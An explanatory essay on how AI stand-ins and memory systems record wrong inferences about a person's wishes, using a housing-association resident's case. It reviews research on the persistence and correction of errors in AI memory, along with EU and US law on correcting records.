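The association seeks concert committee volunteers among residents not listed as opposed. The committee therefore lacks the one resident who was a sound engineer, and perhaps anyone who objects to locking the gate at nine. If the speakers sound terrible and Ruth writes to complain, a clerk who opens her file will probably take the letter as further proof that she dislikes concerts.

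Researchers call a prediction performative when it influences the thing it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the idea to the economist Morgenstern, who argued that any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it predicted. A traffic forecast can turn out wrong because drivers who see it take another road, while a recommendation can turn out right because people watch what a website shows them. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) studies the case closest to Ruth's, in which a prediction about a person directly affects what happens to that person.

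This can produce convincing but worthless evidence, as with the film nights. Suppose residents who like film nights attend 60% of the ones they are invited to, and residents who dislike them attend 5%. Without an invitation, both groups attend 5%, because they occasionally hear about one from a neighbour. The association holds six film nights and does not invite Ruth. Whether or not she likes them, there is a 74% chance that she attends none.

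Suppose the software starts from even odds and treats every absence as though Ruth had ignored an invitation. People who dislike film nights miss 95% of the ones they are invited to, and people who like them miss 40%. Each absence therefore multiplies the odds that she dislikes them by 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4. After six absences the odds are about 179:1, a probability of more than 99%. But residents without invitations stay away 95% of the time whether they like film nights or not, so the correct multiplier is 0.95 ÷ 0.95, or 1, and the six absences are not evidence of her taste in films. The association could avoid this mistake by recording whom it invited as well as who came.

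Checking the prediction against what happened cannot show what Ruth wants, because the prediction determines whether she is invited. If the association predicts that she will stay away, it sends no invitation and she stays away. If it predicted that she would come, it would invite her and she probably would, so either prediction would look accurate. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) points out that a self-fulfilling loop can start from a wrong classification as well as a right one. The loop can continue into later models if developers train them on the results, a pattern that *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls an outcome feedback loop.

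The loop could also break if Ruth saw her neighbours carrying chairs into the courtyard, asked why nobody had told her, and turned up to the next film night. This is less likely when the association's mistake is an omission, because she would not notice a missing committee invitation the way she would notice an unwanted offer of a flat in her letterbox. The theory does not predict how often records made by stand-ins produce such loops. To measure this, an association would have to invite some of the residents it had listed as opposed.

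### How long a planted error lasts

In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed errors through conversations with a chatbot that has a memory, and studied two ways a wrong answer can affect later ones. The chatbot may store the wrong answer and read it again later, or the wrong answer may change what the user asks next. For example, if a stand-in tells the events officer that Ruth opposes evening events, he might reply, "Which daytime events would she prefer?" That question carries the error forward even if the stand-in has stored nothing.

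The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers built 144 conversations of 15 turns each, covering users' preferences, profiles, plans, routines, decisions and constraints. A larger language model played the user.
2. At the third turn, they prepared a correct answer and a wrong one that were otherwise as similar as possible.
3. They continued each conversation in four versions. In one, both the memory and the simulated user received the correct answer. In the others, the wrong answer went to the memory only, to the user only, or to both.
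4. They followed the next 12 turns, checking the chatbot's memory, its ordinary answers and its replies to direct questions about the fact in dispute.

Comparing the four versions shows how much each pathway contributes. The researchers used two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo3-7B, each with about 7 billion parameters. They kept only the conversations in which the wrong answer had entered the memory, 125 for Qwen and 120 for OLMo, so the results describe what happens after a system stores an error, not how often it stores one.

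The error's influence on ordinary answers faded quickly. One turn after both pathways received the wrong answer, the error appeared more often than in the clean version, by 58 percentage points for Qwen and 64 for OLMo. After 12 turns, the differences were 4 and 7 points. Errors lasted longer in the memory itself, and direct questions could still elicit them after they had disappeared from ordinary answers. The memory pathway generally had a stronger and more persistent effect than the other pathway.

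The researchers then tried to repair the damage a few turns after the error, using only Qwen. The table shows how much more often direct questions brought out the error after the attempted repair than in the clean version. A value of 0.178 means 17.8 percentage points.

| What the researchers repaired | Remaining error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.178 | – |
| The conversation | 0.129 | 27.5% |
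| The memory | 0.053 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

Correcting the stored text fixed most of the problem, but the conversation could still bring the error back. This suggests that the association should correct Ruth's entry and also review the plans and emails that were based on it. The exact percentages may not apply to other systems.

The fading is reassuring, but it depended on how the memory worked. In the main experiment, the chatbot rewrote its whole memory after every exchange, so an error could drop out at each rewrite. When the researchers instead stored each exchange as a separate entry and retrieved the three most relevant, the error remained in memory at a high rate throughout. A residents' database is more like this second design. Wrong preferences were the most persistent kind of error in Qwen, but wrong plans lasted longer in OLMo.

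In both this experiment and *MemDoctor*, researchers chose the errors and knew the right answers. Neither tested stereotyped guesses about what a person wants, which may be harder to correct. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that models adopted an outside source's error more often when it matched a wrong answer that was already plausible to them. A model that reads Ruth's age may already treat it as plausible that she dislikes noise at night, and so be less likely to question an entry that says she does.

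## Finding and correcting a wrong record in practice

In November a neighbour mentions how good the film nights have been, and Ruth asks the housing office why it never invited her. She now has six tasks. The times in this table are only examples, for a case in which everyone she contacts is helpful.

| Task | What Ruth does | Her time |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that the entry exists | Hears about the film nights by chance, seven months after the guess | None |
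| See it | Asks the office what it holds on her, proves who she is and chases a reply | 1 hour |
| Show that it is wrong | Writes to explain that she wants the concerts and never said otherwise | 1.5 hours |
| Change it | Rings to check that a clerk has altered the entry itself | 0.5 hours |
| Reach the copies and the conclusions drawn from it | Contacts the lettings team, the repairs contractor and the council | 3 hours |
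| Stop it coming back | Corrects her stand-in's memory and checks her file after each of the next four consultations | 2 hours |

Undoing the answer takes eight hours in total, although Ruth could have answered the question herself in a minute. The burden of correction is the work, cost and proof needed to correct a record, and who bears them. Here Ruth bears nearly all of it, although she made none of the mistakes. The first task takes her no time, but she could not have started the others without it, and it depended on a neighbour's remark.

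The third task is hard, even though Ruth knows better than anyone what she thinks. The entry looks like something she said earlier, so a clerk who reads her letter may conclude that she has changed her mind or is being difficult. She can't produce evidence that she never said it. The software company may have logs showing that the stand-in inferred the answer, but Ruth would have to know to ask for them.

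A correction may also never reach the record. If Ruth tells the events officer that she would love to come on Friday, he may add her to Friday's list and leave the database unchanged. Similarly, users of AI agents often correct an agent's answer without asking it to change what it has stored. *MindMemOS* (2026), a design for AI memory, looks for such corrections and tries to update the memory to match. Most users would need that help. According to research reviewed in *What should AI forget?* (2026), they often have an incomplete idea of what an AI system remembers and how it uses those memories. Even when a system shows people its memories, they have to notice the bad ones and fix them one at a time.

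### How Habermolt handles correction

Habermolt, the public platform where AI agents deliberate for their users, makes several of these tasks much easier than the housing association does. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* presents users' continuing ability to correct the agent as part of the basic idea. Users can edit the agent's memory, its opinions, its rankings and any statement it has proposed. They can also ask the agent to rewrite an opinion, or withdraw it, and the platform then recalculates the group's result.

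An agent usually joins debates on its own schedule and writes from memory, but a user can also send it to a particular debate, and it then interviews them on the topic first. Its instructions for writing an opinion require a clear opening claim and forbid phrases such as "however" and "on the other hand". If its memory gives no clear signal, the agent is supposed to say that it has no clear position. It would have been better for Ruth if her stand-in had done this.

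Users are usually absent when their agents take part, so the platform sends each user a weekly email about one of their agent's actions, with a link to the page where they can change it. A language model chooses the action by comparing each unreviewed one with the agent's memory and scoring the risk that it misrepresents the user. This can catch an action that conflicts with the memory, but it would probably miss an error in the memory itself. If the memory wrongly recorded that Ruth opposed evening events, an opinion against film nights would match it and get a low risk score.

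Opinions that agents write from memory seem to reflect the person less than they should. Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions in each debate were using cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts' meaning and gives identical texts a score of 1. The 766 opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, while the 33 that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all of those agents had what the researchers counted as a substantial memory, but the threshold was only 200 characters, or about two sentences.

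Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike, at 0.747. Among autonomous opinions, those from agents with longer memories, and so more information about their users, were slightly more similar to the rest of the debate (a weak correlation of 0.15).

These figures fit the flattening found in other studies, but they don't prove that the agents misrepresented anyone. People who sit through an interview on a topic may already hold more distinctive views about it, and 33 opinions is a small sample. Users with longer memories may also resemble one another. A fairer test would interview the same people after their agents had written from memory, and compare the two opinions.

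### Why so few users revised an opinion

By the end of May 2026, 91 users had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by Habermolt, and only eight had ever revised one. Low and colleagues also report that 82% of opinions had never been revised, and they describe the two figures as showing the same pattern.

The two figures are hard to reconcile if users made all the revisions. If 18% of the platform's 2,404 opinions had changed, that would be about 433, or 54 for each of the eight users, but the average agent had only about 15 opinions. The two figures may cover different groups, since the 91 users exclude people who ran their agents elsewhere. The instructions for agents' scheduled runs also include a tool for updating opinions, so agents probably made many of the revisions themselves. The 18% is therefore not a reliable measure of how often people corrected their agents, and the count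 of eight users is a better guide.

Eight out of 91 is about 9%, and several explanations would produce that number equally well. Suppose that everyone who finds a wrong opinion revises it. The share of users who revise is then

*share who know they can check × share of those who look × share of those who find something wrong*.

| Explanation | Know | Look | Find something wrong | Revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
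| Satisfaction | 100% | 100% | 9% | 9% |
| Inattention | 100% | 9% | 100% | 9% |
| Ignorance | 9% | 100% | 100% | 9% |

The agents serve nearly everyone well in the first row but may misrepresent every user in the other two. A low revision rate doesn't show which is happening, since silence alone isn't consent. The effort of revising could lower the rate further.

A little evidence helps decide between these explanations. Over 22 days, 13 users took 48 final actions on what their agents had done, such as approving or editing it. Only eight users ever revised an opinion, so at least five of the 13 must have responded in some other way, presumably by approving. So some users did look and were content. But roughly half of the 15 criticisms that users sent their agents came after a single email in which the team had picked out opinions likely to be wrong. Users evidently had objections that they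 didn't raise until prompted, which suggests that satisfaction is not the whole explanation. Because the team had chosen the worst cases, we can't tell from the responses how common such objections would be. Asking randomly chosen users about randomly chosen opinions would give a much better estimate.

In their criticisms, many users wanted to soften a claim, for example by changing AI as "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure. Others wanted the agent to mention a second option alongside the one it had chosen. One might expect both complaints when an agent's instructions forbid hedging and two-sided answers. One user found the text too hard to understand.

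The 15 criticisms came from 12 exchanges. Nine of these ended with the user saving a new version, and the other three ended with the user giving up. In one of those three, a user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the historical point but still favoured a world government, and the user left. Users had added whole sentences by hand to two of the nine saved versions, so even someone who finds an error and complains about it may have to write the correction themselves.

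### Corrections that leave past opinions unchanged

When users did correct an opinion, the change usually reached the agent's memory too, so later opinions could reflect it. Opinions the agent had already given in similar debates stayed as they were, and the user would have to find and revise each one.

Suppose an agent has written 15 opinions and an error in its memory has affected six. If the user takes two minutes to read each opinion and five minutes to fix each bad one, the job takes an hour. With 150 opinions and the same error rate, it takes ten hours. The users who rely on the platform most therefore face the most work, though Low and colleagues note that few people have run into this yet because so few revise anything. They recommend splitting the memory into separate items and linking each item to the opinions it influenced.

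The platform also cannot tell a correction from an update. If a user edits an opinion because the agent misread her, the old opinions need fixing too. But if she edits it because the group's statement persuaded her, the old opinions may accurately record what she used to think. Low and colleagues suggest asking users whether an edit is a correction or an update when they make it.

Storing two dates would help to preserve the answer, but only if somebody asks Ruth. *Reglos* (2026), another memory design, records when each fact holds and, separately, when the system learned it. It also keeps the source messages and labels each entry as the user's own belief, an objective fact or something the assistant said. If Ruth writes on 10 November that she has always wanted the concerts, the association learned this in November but it was already true in April, so the association needs to review every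 decision since April. If she had changed her mind that week, both dates would be 10 November and the earlier decisions could stand.

### When a system has the new information but uses the old

Suppose Ruth's letter is now in her file, but the old entry is still there too. An AI assistant that reads both has to recognise that the letter overrides the entry, and then act accordingly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested a hard version of this problem, using 400 scenarios in which a user's later remark makes an earlier memory out of date without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions having broken a leg.

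The researchers placed both remarks in a long conversation history and asked three kinds of question:

- **Direct:** does the user still cycle to work?
- **With a false assumption:** since the user cycles every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- **Ordinary:** can you suggest how the user should commute this week?

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the existing systems, with 55.2% overall. When both remarks concerned the same fact, such as where the user lived, it answered 92% of the direct questions correctly but only 30% of those with a false assumption. An events officer might well ask a question of the second kind, such as "Since Ruth dislikes evening events, which daytime events would suit her?" The assistant could then suggest a coffee morning even with her letter in its input.

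Separate memory systems had similar trouble. LightMem, the best of the five existing systems, found the new information for more than two thirds of the questions. The failure came earlier, when it stored that information. The old entry was among the three closest matches to the new one in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those old entries for an update. The rest stayed beside the new information, with nothing to show which was current.

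Chao and colleagues then built a prototype, CUPMEM, that reviews related entries when new information is stored. A model decides whether to keep each entry, replace it, mark it as out of date or treat it as unknown. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly through gains on direct questions and false assumptions. On ordinary requests, the prototype scored only 32% when both remarks concerned the same fact and 43% when the change was less direct, so it often detected a change but did not give suitable advice. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) reports that a later repair method raised the score on this test from 0.686 to 0.736 but did not improve results on a harder set of questions.

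These results probably overstate the difficulty in Ruth's case, since she states outright in her letter that the entry is wrong. Some of the intended answers in *STALE* are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who lived in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the system is supposed to infer that the user has moved, though a cautious assistant might infer a holiday instead. The models tested were current in early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

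Direct replacements are much easier to handle. In a test from *TEPA* (2026) where later statements plainly replaced earlier ones, a system that kept only the latest value answered 89% of questions correctly, compared with 58% for one that kept everything. But always keeping the latest value would be risky for the association. If Ruth's stand-in answered another consultation in December from its old memory, its guess would be newer than her November letter and would replace it. The rule needs an exception so that a guess never overrides the person's own words, even when the guess is newer.

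### Errors that last or return

The problem tends to grow as a history gets longer. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten users who talked to an assistant over a week, a month or a quarter. Over the quarter, each user added, changed or withdrew information about 1,171 times on average, and more than a third of these were changes or withdrawals. These users stated their changes in conversation, unlike those in *STALE*.

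The researchers wanted a score that fell when an answer relied on outdated information, even if the answer also contained the right facts. They used

*max(0, P − λ × (1 − F))*,

where *P* is the share of the required current facts that the answer includes, *F* is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the number of all facts checked. Suppose a good book recommendation should reflect three current preferences and avoid one old one. An answer that reflects two of the three and also relies on the old one has *P* = 2/3, *F* = 0 and λ = 1/4, so it scores 0.42. A test that looked only for current facts would give it 0.67.

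Scores from three tasks were added together, for a maximum of 300. Across six memory systems, the average penalty for using outdated information rose from 18.2 points after a week to 29.5 after a quarter. For ordinary language models that read the conversations directly, it fell from 32.6 to 17.8 because the longer histories no longer fitted into the text they could read at once. Old and new facts dropped out together, so the lower penalty doesn't mean the models got better at discarding outdated information.

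The researchers also examined 25 poor recommendations by the best memory system for that task and traced 16 of them to outdated memories. One user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the system still suggested a historical biography. The users were simulated and all six memory systems relied on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model, so the rates may be lower in current products. The upward trend matters more than the exact rates for a residents' database, because it runs for years.

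An AI system can also correct one error in its memory and keep another, even when the same evidence contradicts both. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) follows an AI agent that rewrote its memory after every step of a text-based science game. At one point, the memory placed the agent in the bathroom and an unknown substance in a metal pot. The game then showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. In its next rewrite, the agent corrected the room but left the substance in the pot.

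The false claim about the pot persisted through several more reports that it was empty, then became vague and disappeared without any correction. The agent had fixed the mistake about the room, but it came back later. Choi and colleagues examined only this one episode, which they chose after the fact, so it shows that such things can happen but not how often. Still, it is a reason for Ruth to check her file more than once, since she would have found it in order if she had looked the day after the correction.

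If the clerk only deletes "opposes evening events", the stand-in will probably make the same guess again from the rest of the file. The association needs to replace the guess with what Ruth said, so that the next consultation starts from that.

### Tracing what the error has affected

The fifth task, reaching the copies and conclusions, is the longest in Ruth's table, and deletion helps little with it. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) tested a memory system that wrote 967 memories of its own from 2,795 turns of conversation. Deleting the message behind one of these memories does not delete the memory. One version of mem0, the memory system that Kwon tested with hearsay, copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

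To reach everything, a system has to know which entries rest on which others. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, propose storing these links and following them whenever an entry turns out to be out of date. The idea goes back to programs from the 1970s that withdrew a conclusion when one of its premises failed. In PACMI, a language model first decides which entries the new information directly replaces. The system then follows the links from those entries and gives each one it reaches a new status. Applied to Ruth's file, the result might look like this:

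| Entry | Connection to Ruth's letter | New status |
|---|---|---|
| "Opposes evening events" | The letter replaces it | Superseded |
| "Sensitive to noise" | Rests on the entry above | Needs verification |
| Offer of a flat in a quieter block | A decision that used the noise entry | Historical only |
| "Prefers email to post" | None | Active |

The system keeps every entry. It ranks active entries first and superseded ones last for questions about the present, and gives older entries more weight for questions about the past. A separate check looks for questions that assume something out of date, such as the events officer's question about daytime events, and supplies the current fact.

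Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 invented cases, each with six stored memories, one new fact and three questions. PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers, compared with 29 for the best alternative. The whole difference came from questions with a false assumption, which PACMI answered correctly 97% of the time and the alternative 71%. However, the check can require an extra call to a language model for every question.

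Following the links would help Ruth most, but the evidence for it is weaker. Without it the system made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057). Removing the check for false assumptions, along with the correction it adds to the prompt, raised the errors from 3 to 50 in 100 questions. The small scale of the test may explain why following links made less difference. Each case had only six memories and each answer had room for five entries, so the new fact nearly always reached the model anyway. Following links could matter more in a database with thousands of entries, but nobody has shown this for PACMI.

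The researchers also supplied the links by hand. A working system would have to record them as it made each entry or reconstruct them afterwards, and reconstruction may be impossible. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI memory, points out that condensing memories into summaries destroys the links that a deletion would need to follow. If the lettings software never recorded why it wrote "sensitive to noise", PACMI would leave that entry active.

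The cases also did not test whether the system would withdraw too much, because every entry that depended on the outdated one was itself affected. In reality, Ruth might have complained about a neighbour's drilling, which would support "sensitive to noise" independently of the concerts. "Needs verification" is a sensible status for such an entry, because it prompts somebody to check it. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) takes a stricter approach, withdrawing everything derived from a bad entry and restoring only what passes a check. That would protect Ruth sooner, but valid entries would be unavailable until they were checked.

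Another problem is that the test covered only updates, not corrections. "Superseded" is the right label for a city where someone used to live. Applied to Ruth's entry, it would imply that she opposed evening events until November, and a question about her views in the spring would return the false answer. PACMI's software has separate statuses for contradicted entries and for conclusions derived from them, but the published test did not use these statuses.

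Keeping the old text still has advantages. When Wang and colleagues tried a system that overwrote its memories, it answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly. Ruth may need the old entry to find out why she missed six film nights. The association could keep the entry with a label such as "never her view: inferred by software in April, corrected by Ruth in November", and bar its staff and software from using it in decisions.

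Links inside the association's database also can't correct the copies of Ruth's entry held by the repairs contractor and the council. If the association kept a list of where it had sent the entry, the office could forward her letter to everyone on the list in a few minutes, instead of Ruth spending three hours contacting them herself.

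## What the law requires of the person and of the record keeper

Suppose the housing office refuses to change Ruth's entry and insists that it is accurate because her stand-in told the association that she opposed the concerts. The stand-in did say this, but Ruth does not oppose them. The association's legal duties depend largely on whether the entry records what the stand-in said or states Ruth's own position.

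The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, discusses a similar case in which a doctor records a diagnosis that later tests show was wrong. The ICO considers the record accurate because it correctly reports what the doctor thought at the time, and says it may help whoever treats the patient next. If the patient challenges the diagnosis, the ICO considers it good practice to add a note of the challenge and the reasons for it.

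The association could rely on this reasoning if its entry read "AI stand-in answered that Ruth probably opposes the concerts, 14 April". But the entry reads only "opposes evening events". Readers know that a diagnosis is a doctor's judgement, but they assume that residents themselves expressed the views in a list like this one. Because the entry leaves out the source, it makes a false statement about Ruth instead of correctly reporting a guess. It also misstates the guess, which was only about concerts.

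### Whether a guess can be inaccurate in EU law

If the association has to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, Article 5 requires it to keep personal data accurate in light of the purposes it uses the data for, and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. The association must also be able to show that it complies. The UK has kept largely the same rules.

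Zuiderveen Borgesius and Hallinan (2020) argue in *Opinions can be incorrect! In our opinion* that this duty can apply to opinions, although some lawyers think that only facts can be inaccurate. They explain in IAPP's *Why the accuracy principle should apply to opinions* that an opinion about someone combines facts with a way of interpreting them, and that both can be more or less accurate. The stand-in had the right facts about Ruth's age, address and emails, but it in effect assumed that older people dislike noise at night, which was too unreliable a way of interpreting those facts to establish her view. To protect free speech, they would apply the duty flexibly, for example by allowing more room for error in political opinions.

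The Court of Justice of the European Union has dealt with this question in two main cases. In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see the internal document in which an official had analysed their cases. The Court held that the facts about them in the document were their personal data but the legal analysis was not, so they could not use data protection law to have the analysis corrected.

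In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant who had failed an exam in Ireland asked for his script. The Court accepted that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. His mistakes did not make the data inaccurate, because the purpose of the exam was to find out what he knew. But the Court said the data could be inaccurate if someone had mixed up the scripts and attributed another candidate's answers to him. Ruth's complaint is much like the mix-up, since the association has attributed to her an answer she never gave.

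Scholars disagree about how far people can correct inferences under these rulings. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, conclude that people generally can't use data protection law to correct an inference, even an objectively wrong one, though they think later rulings might allow it in some cases. Häuselmann and Custers (2024), in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*, consider this a misreading. In their view, the Court only stopped people from improving their exam answers afterwards or rewriting an official's legal analysis, and the right to correction otherwise covers inferences, including those made by AI. They accept that the right does not let people make others change their value judgements.

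If the association presents its entry as Ruth's position, she has a good case on either view, because she would not be asking it to change its own opinion of her.

### What Ruth can ask for

Under Article 15, Ruth can ask for a copy of the data the association holds about her and any available information about where it came from. Wachter and Mittelstadt worried that organisations could answer such requests by naming only the categories of recipients they had shared data with. The CJEU ruled in 2023 that people who ask are normally entitled to know the actual recipients, so the association should name the repairs contractor and the council if Ruth asks.

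Article 16 entitles Ruth to have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of her own. Article 18 lets her demand that the association store a disputed entry but not use it, with a few exceptions, while it checks whether the entry is accurate. During that time, the events officer could not use the entry to leave her off the next invitation list. Article 19 requires the association to tell everyone who received the data about a correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The association normally has a month to respond to her requests and can take up to two more months if they are complicated.

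All of this depends on Ruth knowing that there is something to ask about. Häuselmann and Custers point out that organisations don't have to tell people which specific inferences they have drawn from information those people supplied. Research they cite found that organisations often treat inferences as trade secrets and withhold them even when people ask for their data. However, the CJEU has held that the right to a copy includes data an organisation generated itself.

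Article 14 might have helped Ruth earlier, because it requires an organisation to tell people when it obtains data about them from another source. The association obtained Ruth's supposed view from software, but it could reply that the stand-in was hers, so the data came from her. Even if Ruth won that argument, the notice would only have to describe the category of data, such as "views on residents' events", not the view itself. But that might have been enough to make her look in April.

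These rights are also easier to use on a database than on a model. Bonagiri and colleagues note that correction is difficult when a system represents a person through a model's internal state instead of an editable field. A clerk can change a database entry that says "opposes evening events" in a few seconds. If the stand-in's developer had fine-tuned a model on Ruth's emails, the same mistake might not be stored in any single place where someone could correct it.

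### How much evidence an organisation can demand

Someone who asks for a correction under EU law generally has to show that the data are wrong. Häuselmann and Custers conclude from earlier European rulings that this takes evidence others can verify objectively. Such evidence is easy to provide for a date of birth, but nobody can yet verify a prediction about the future, and only the person can verify a feeling. If software records that a man was angry and he says he wasn't, his word is the only direct evidence of how he felt, and Häuselmann and Custers think it would fail this test. Ruth's statement that she wants the concerts might fail for the same reason.

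The CJEU decided *Deldits* in March 2025. According to the Court's press release *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), VP, an Iranian refugee, received protection in Hungary in 2014 because of his transgender identity. His medical certificates stated that he had been born female and that his gender identity was male, but the asylum register listed him as female. The Hungarian authorities had a practice of requiring proof of gender reassignment surgery before changing such an entry.

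In *Deldits*, the CJEU ruled that a public authority must correct inaccurate data about a person's gender identity. The authority can require the person to provide "relevant and sufficient evidence that may reasonably be required", but it can never require proof of surgery. The Court had applied a similar standard in a 2022 case about removing links from Google's search results. The Law Society of Ireland's *CJEU gives ruling on ‘right to be forgotten’* reports that people have to provide only the evidence they can reasonably be expected to look for. Häuselmann and Custers gave the 2022 case little weight because it also involved freedom of expression. *Deldits* is harder to discount because it concerned an ordinary request to correct a register.

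VP had medical certificates, but no equivalent document exists for an opinion about concerts. A signed statement is probably the best evidence Ruth could offer. If the association could reject it for lack of outside proof, she could almost never correct a record of what she thinks. But this argument extends *Deldits*, and a court might not accept it. The ruling relied partly on the strong protection that human rights law gives to gender identity and physical integrity, and that law doesn't give comparable protection to an invitation to a film night.

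A later Hungarian case shows that people can also lose because of what a field is meant to record. According to the law blog EU Law Analysis (2026), a claimant argued that a register had a field for "sex", not "sex at birth", so it should reflect the gender she lived in. Hungary's Supreme Court rejected her claim despite *Deldits*. The association might similarly argue that its field records answers to consultations, including answers from stand-ins. Ruth could reply that the association uses the field to decide whom to invite, which makes sense only if the field records what residents want.

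### The proposed right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt want organisations to justify certain inferences before they make them. Their proposed right would cover inferences that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, and those that are hard to verify but inform important decisions. An organisation would have to explain:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
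2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose;
3. whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable. The association would have had to explain in advance why someone's age was an acceptable basis for recording her view of concerts, and it might well have decided that asking her was easier.

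Häuselmann and Custers doubt that the right would work. An organisation could claim that its methods were reliable, because saying otherwise would mean admitting a GDPR breach, and then use the same claim to resist later requests for correction. They also find terms such as "important decisions" too vague. Wachter and Mittelstadt use the phrase for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which would probably exclude film-night invitations but might include the offer of a flat.

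Organisations would also raise competing interests, and Wachter and Mittelstadt themselves say that lawmakers would have to balance the right against trade secrets, freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* discusses a more basic objection, that people who give up privacy over some information also give it up over whatever others infer from that information. If that is correct, the association may be free to guess Ruth's view from emails she sent it, but it does not follow that the association may record the guess as something she said.

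The right would also cover only whether a method was reasonable, not whether its guess about Ruth was correct. Even if the association could justify its method, residents would still need a way to correct wrong guesses.

### Whether the EU's digital omnibus changes any of this

The EU is considering changes to the GDPR as part of its "digital omnibus", a set of proposals meant to simplify its rules on data and technology. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but this does not change the law. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once the Parliament has agreed its own position. A separate part of the omnibus, on AI rules, has already passed.

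*Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, lists no proposed change to the right to correction, but other proposals could make correction harder. Organisations could refuse a request for data as excessive if they showed that the person intended abuse, for example by sending many identical requests purely to cause harm. Ruth's plan to check her file after each of the next four consultations should not count as abuse, but the association might argue that it does.

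Organisations would also be allowed to give people less information in some low-risk situations. Ponce Del Castillo (2026) warns in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* that violations may become harder to prove if organisations have to document less. This could affect Ruth, because the best evidence that she never gave the answer is a record of how the software produced it.

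The member states also want to make it easier to use personal data for AI. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which relays criticism from the campaign group noyb, companies would be presumed to have a legitimate interest in such processing. That could help the association justify having software guess Ruth's view, but it would not make a wrong guess accurate.

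### Health records and credit reports in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, but it has detailed correction rules for some kinds of records. Two of these rules handle disputes very differently. A federal health privacy rule, 45 CFR 164.526, lets patients ask a doctor, hospital or insurer to amend their records. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute what credit reporting agencies tell lenders about them.

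| | Health records | Credit reports |
|---|---|---|
| What happens after a request | The organisation decides whether the record is accurate and complete | The agency must investigate, and must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify |
| Usual time limit | 60 days, plus up to 30 more | 30 days, plus up to 15 more |
| If the entry stays | The patient can add a statement of disagreement | The person can add a short statement of dispute |
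| Who learns of a change | People the patient names, and others known to hold the information who might rely on it to the patient's detriment | Certain recent recipients, if the person asks |

Under the health rule, both sides of a dispute stay on the record. The organisation can write a rebuttal to the patient's statement, and when it later discloses the disputed information, it must include the exchange or an accurate summary. This suits a diagnosis, because a later doctor may need to know what the first doctor thought and why the patient disagreed. It would work less well for Ruth, whose record would read "opposes evening events; resident disagrees". The events officer would have to choose between Ruth and what looks like an earlier statement by Ruth. Häuselmann and Custers similarly criticise a proposal to keep both versions under EU law, because it is unclear what an organisation would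 have to do with the added statement.

The health rule also generally lets an organisation refuse to amend a record it did not create, unless the patient gives it reason to believe the original source is no longer available. If the same rule applied to housing, the council could send Ruth back to the association. Under the credit rule, the agency has to contact the company that supplied the disputed information, and must delete or modify the information if nobody can verify it.

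In a study published in 2012, the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, helped 1,001 people check their credit reports from the three national credit bureaus. About 26% of them disputed at least one potentially important error, and 21% had a report changed as a result. A change does not prove that the original information was false, because bureaus also delete information they can't verify. About four in five of the people who filed disputes got at least some of the changes they asked for, but they had expert help that most people would not have.

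Later figures are less encouraging. In 2015, the Commission followed up with 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved, and 84 still believed some of the disputed information was wrong. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another federal agency, reported in 2022 that the three credit agencies had provided relief for less than 2% of a large group of complaints in 2021, compared with nearly 25% in 2019. These figures cover only complaints sent to the Bureau, and the credit agencies suspected that credit-repair firms were behind many of them. A rule that favours the person may therefore achieve little if organisations assume that complaints are not genuine.

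### Who should have to prove what Ruth thinks

The argument for making the association prove its entry has three premises:

1. The association created the entry.
2. It holds the information about where the entry came from, or can obtain it more easily than Ruth can.
3. Ruth is the best witness to her own view.

If the association records an inference as her position and she disputes it, the association should therefore have to either show that she expressed that position or stop using the entry.

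Häuselmann and Custers propose a broader rule for all inferences that AI systems make about people. If someone contested an inference, the organisation would have to correct it as requested or stop using it, unless it showed that its own interest in keeping the inference was more important. That may be sensible for a credit score, which is the lender's own assessment. But the association's interest in planning events quickly should not be enough to keep a false statement of Ruth's view, because that interest is no evidence of what she thinks.

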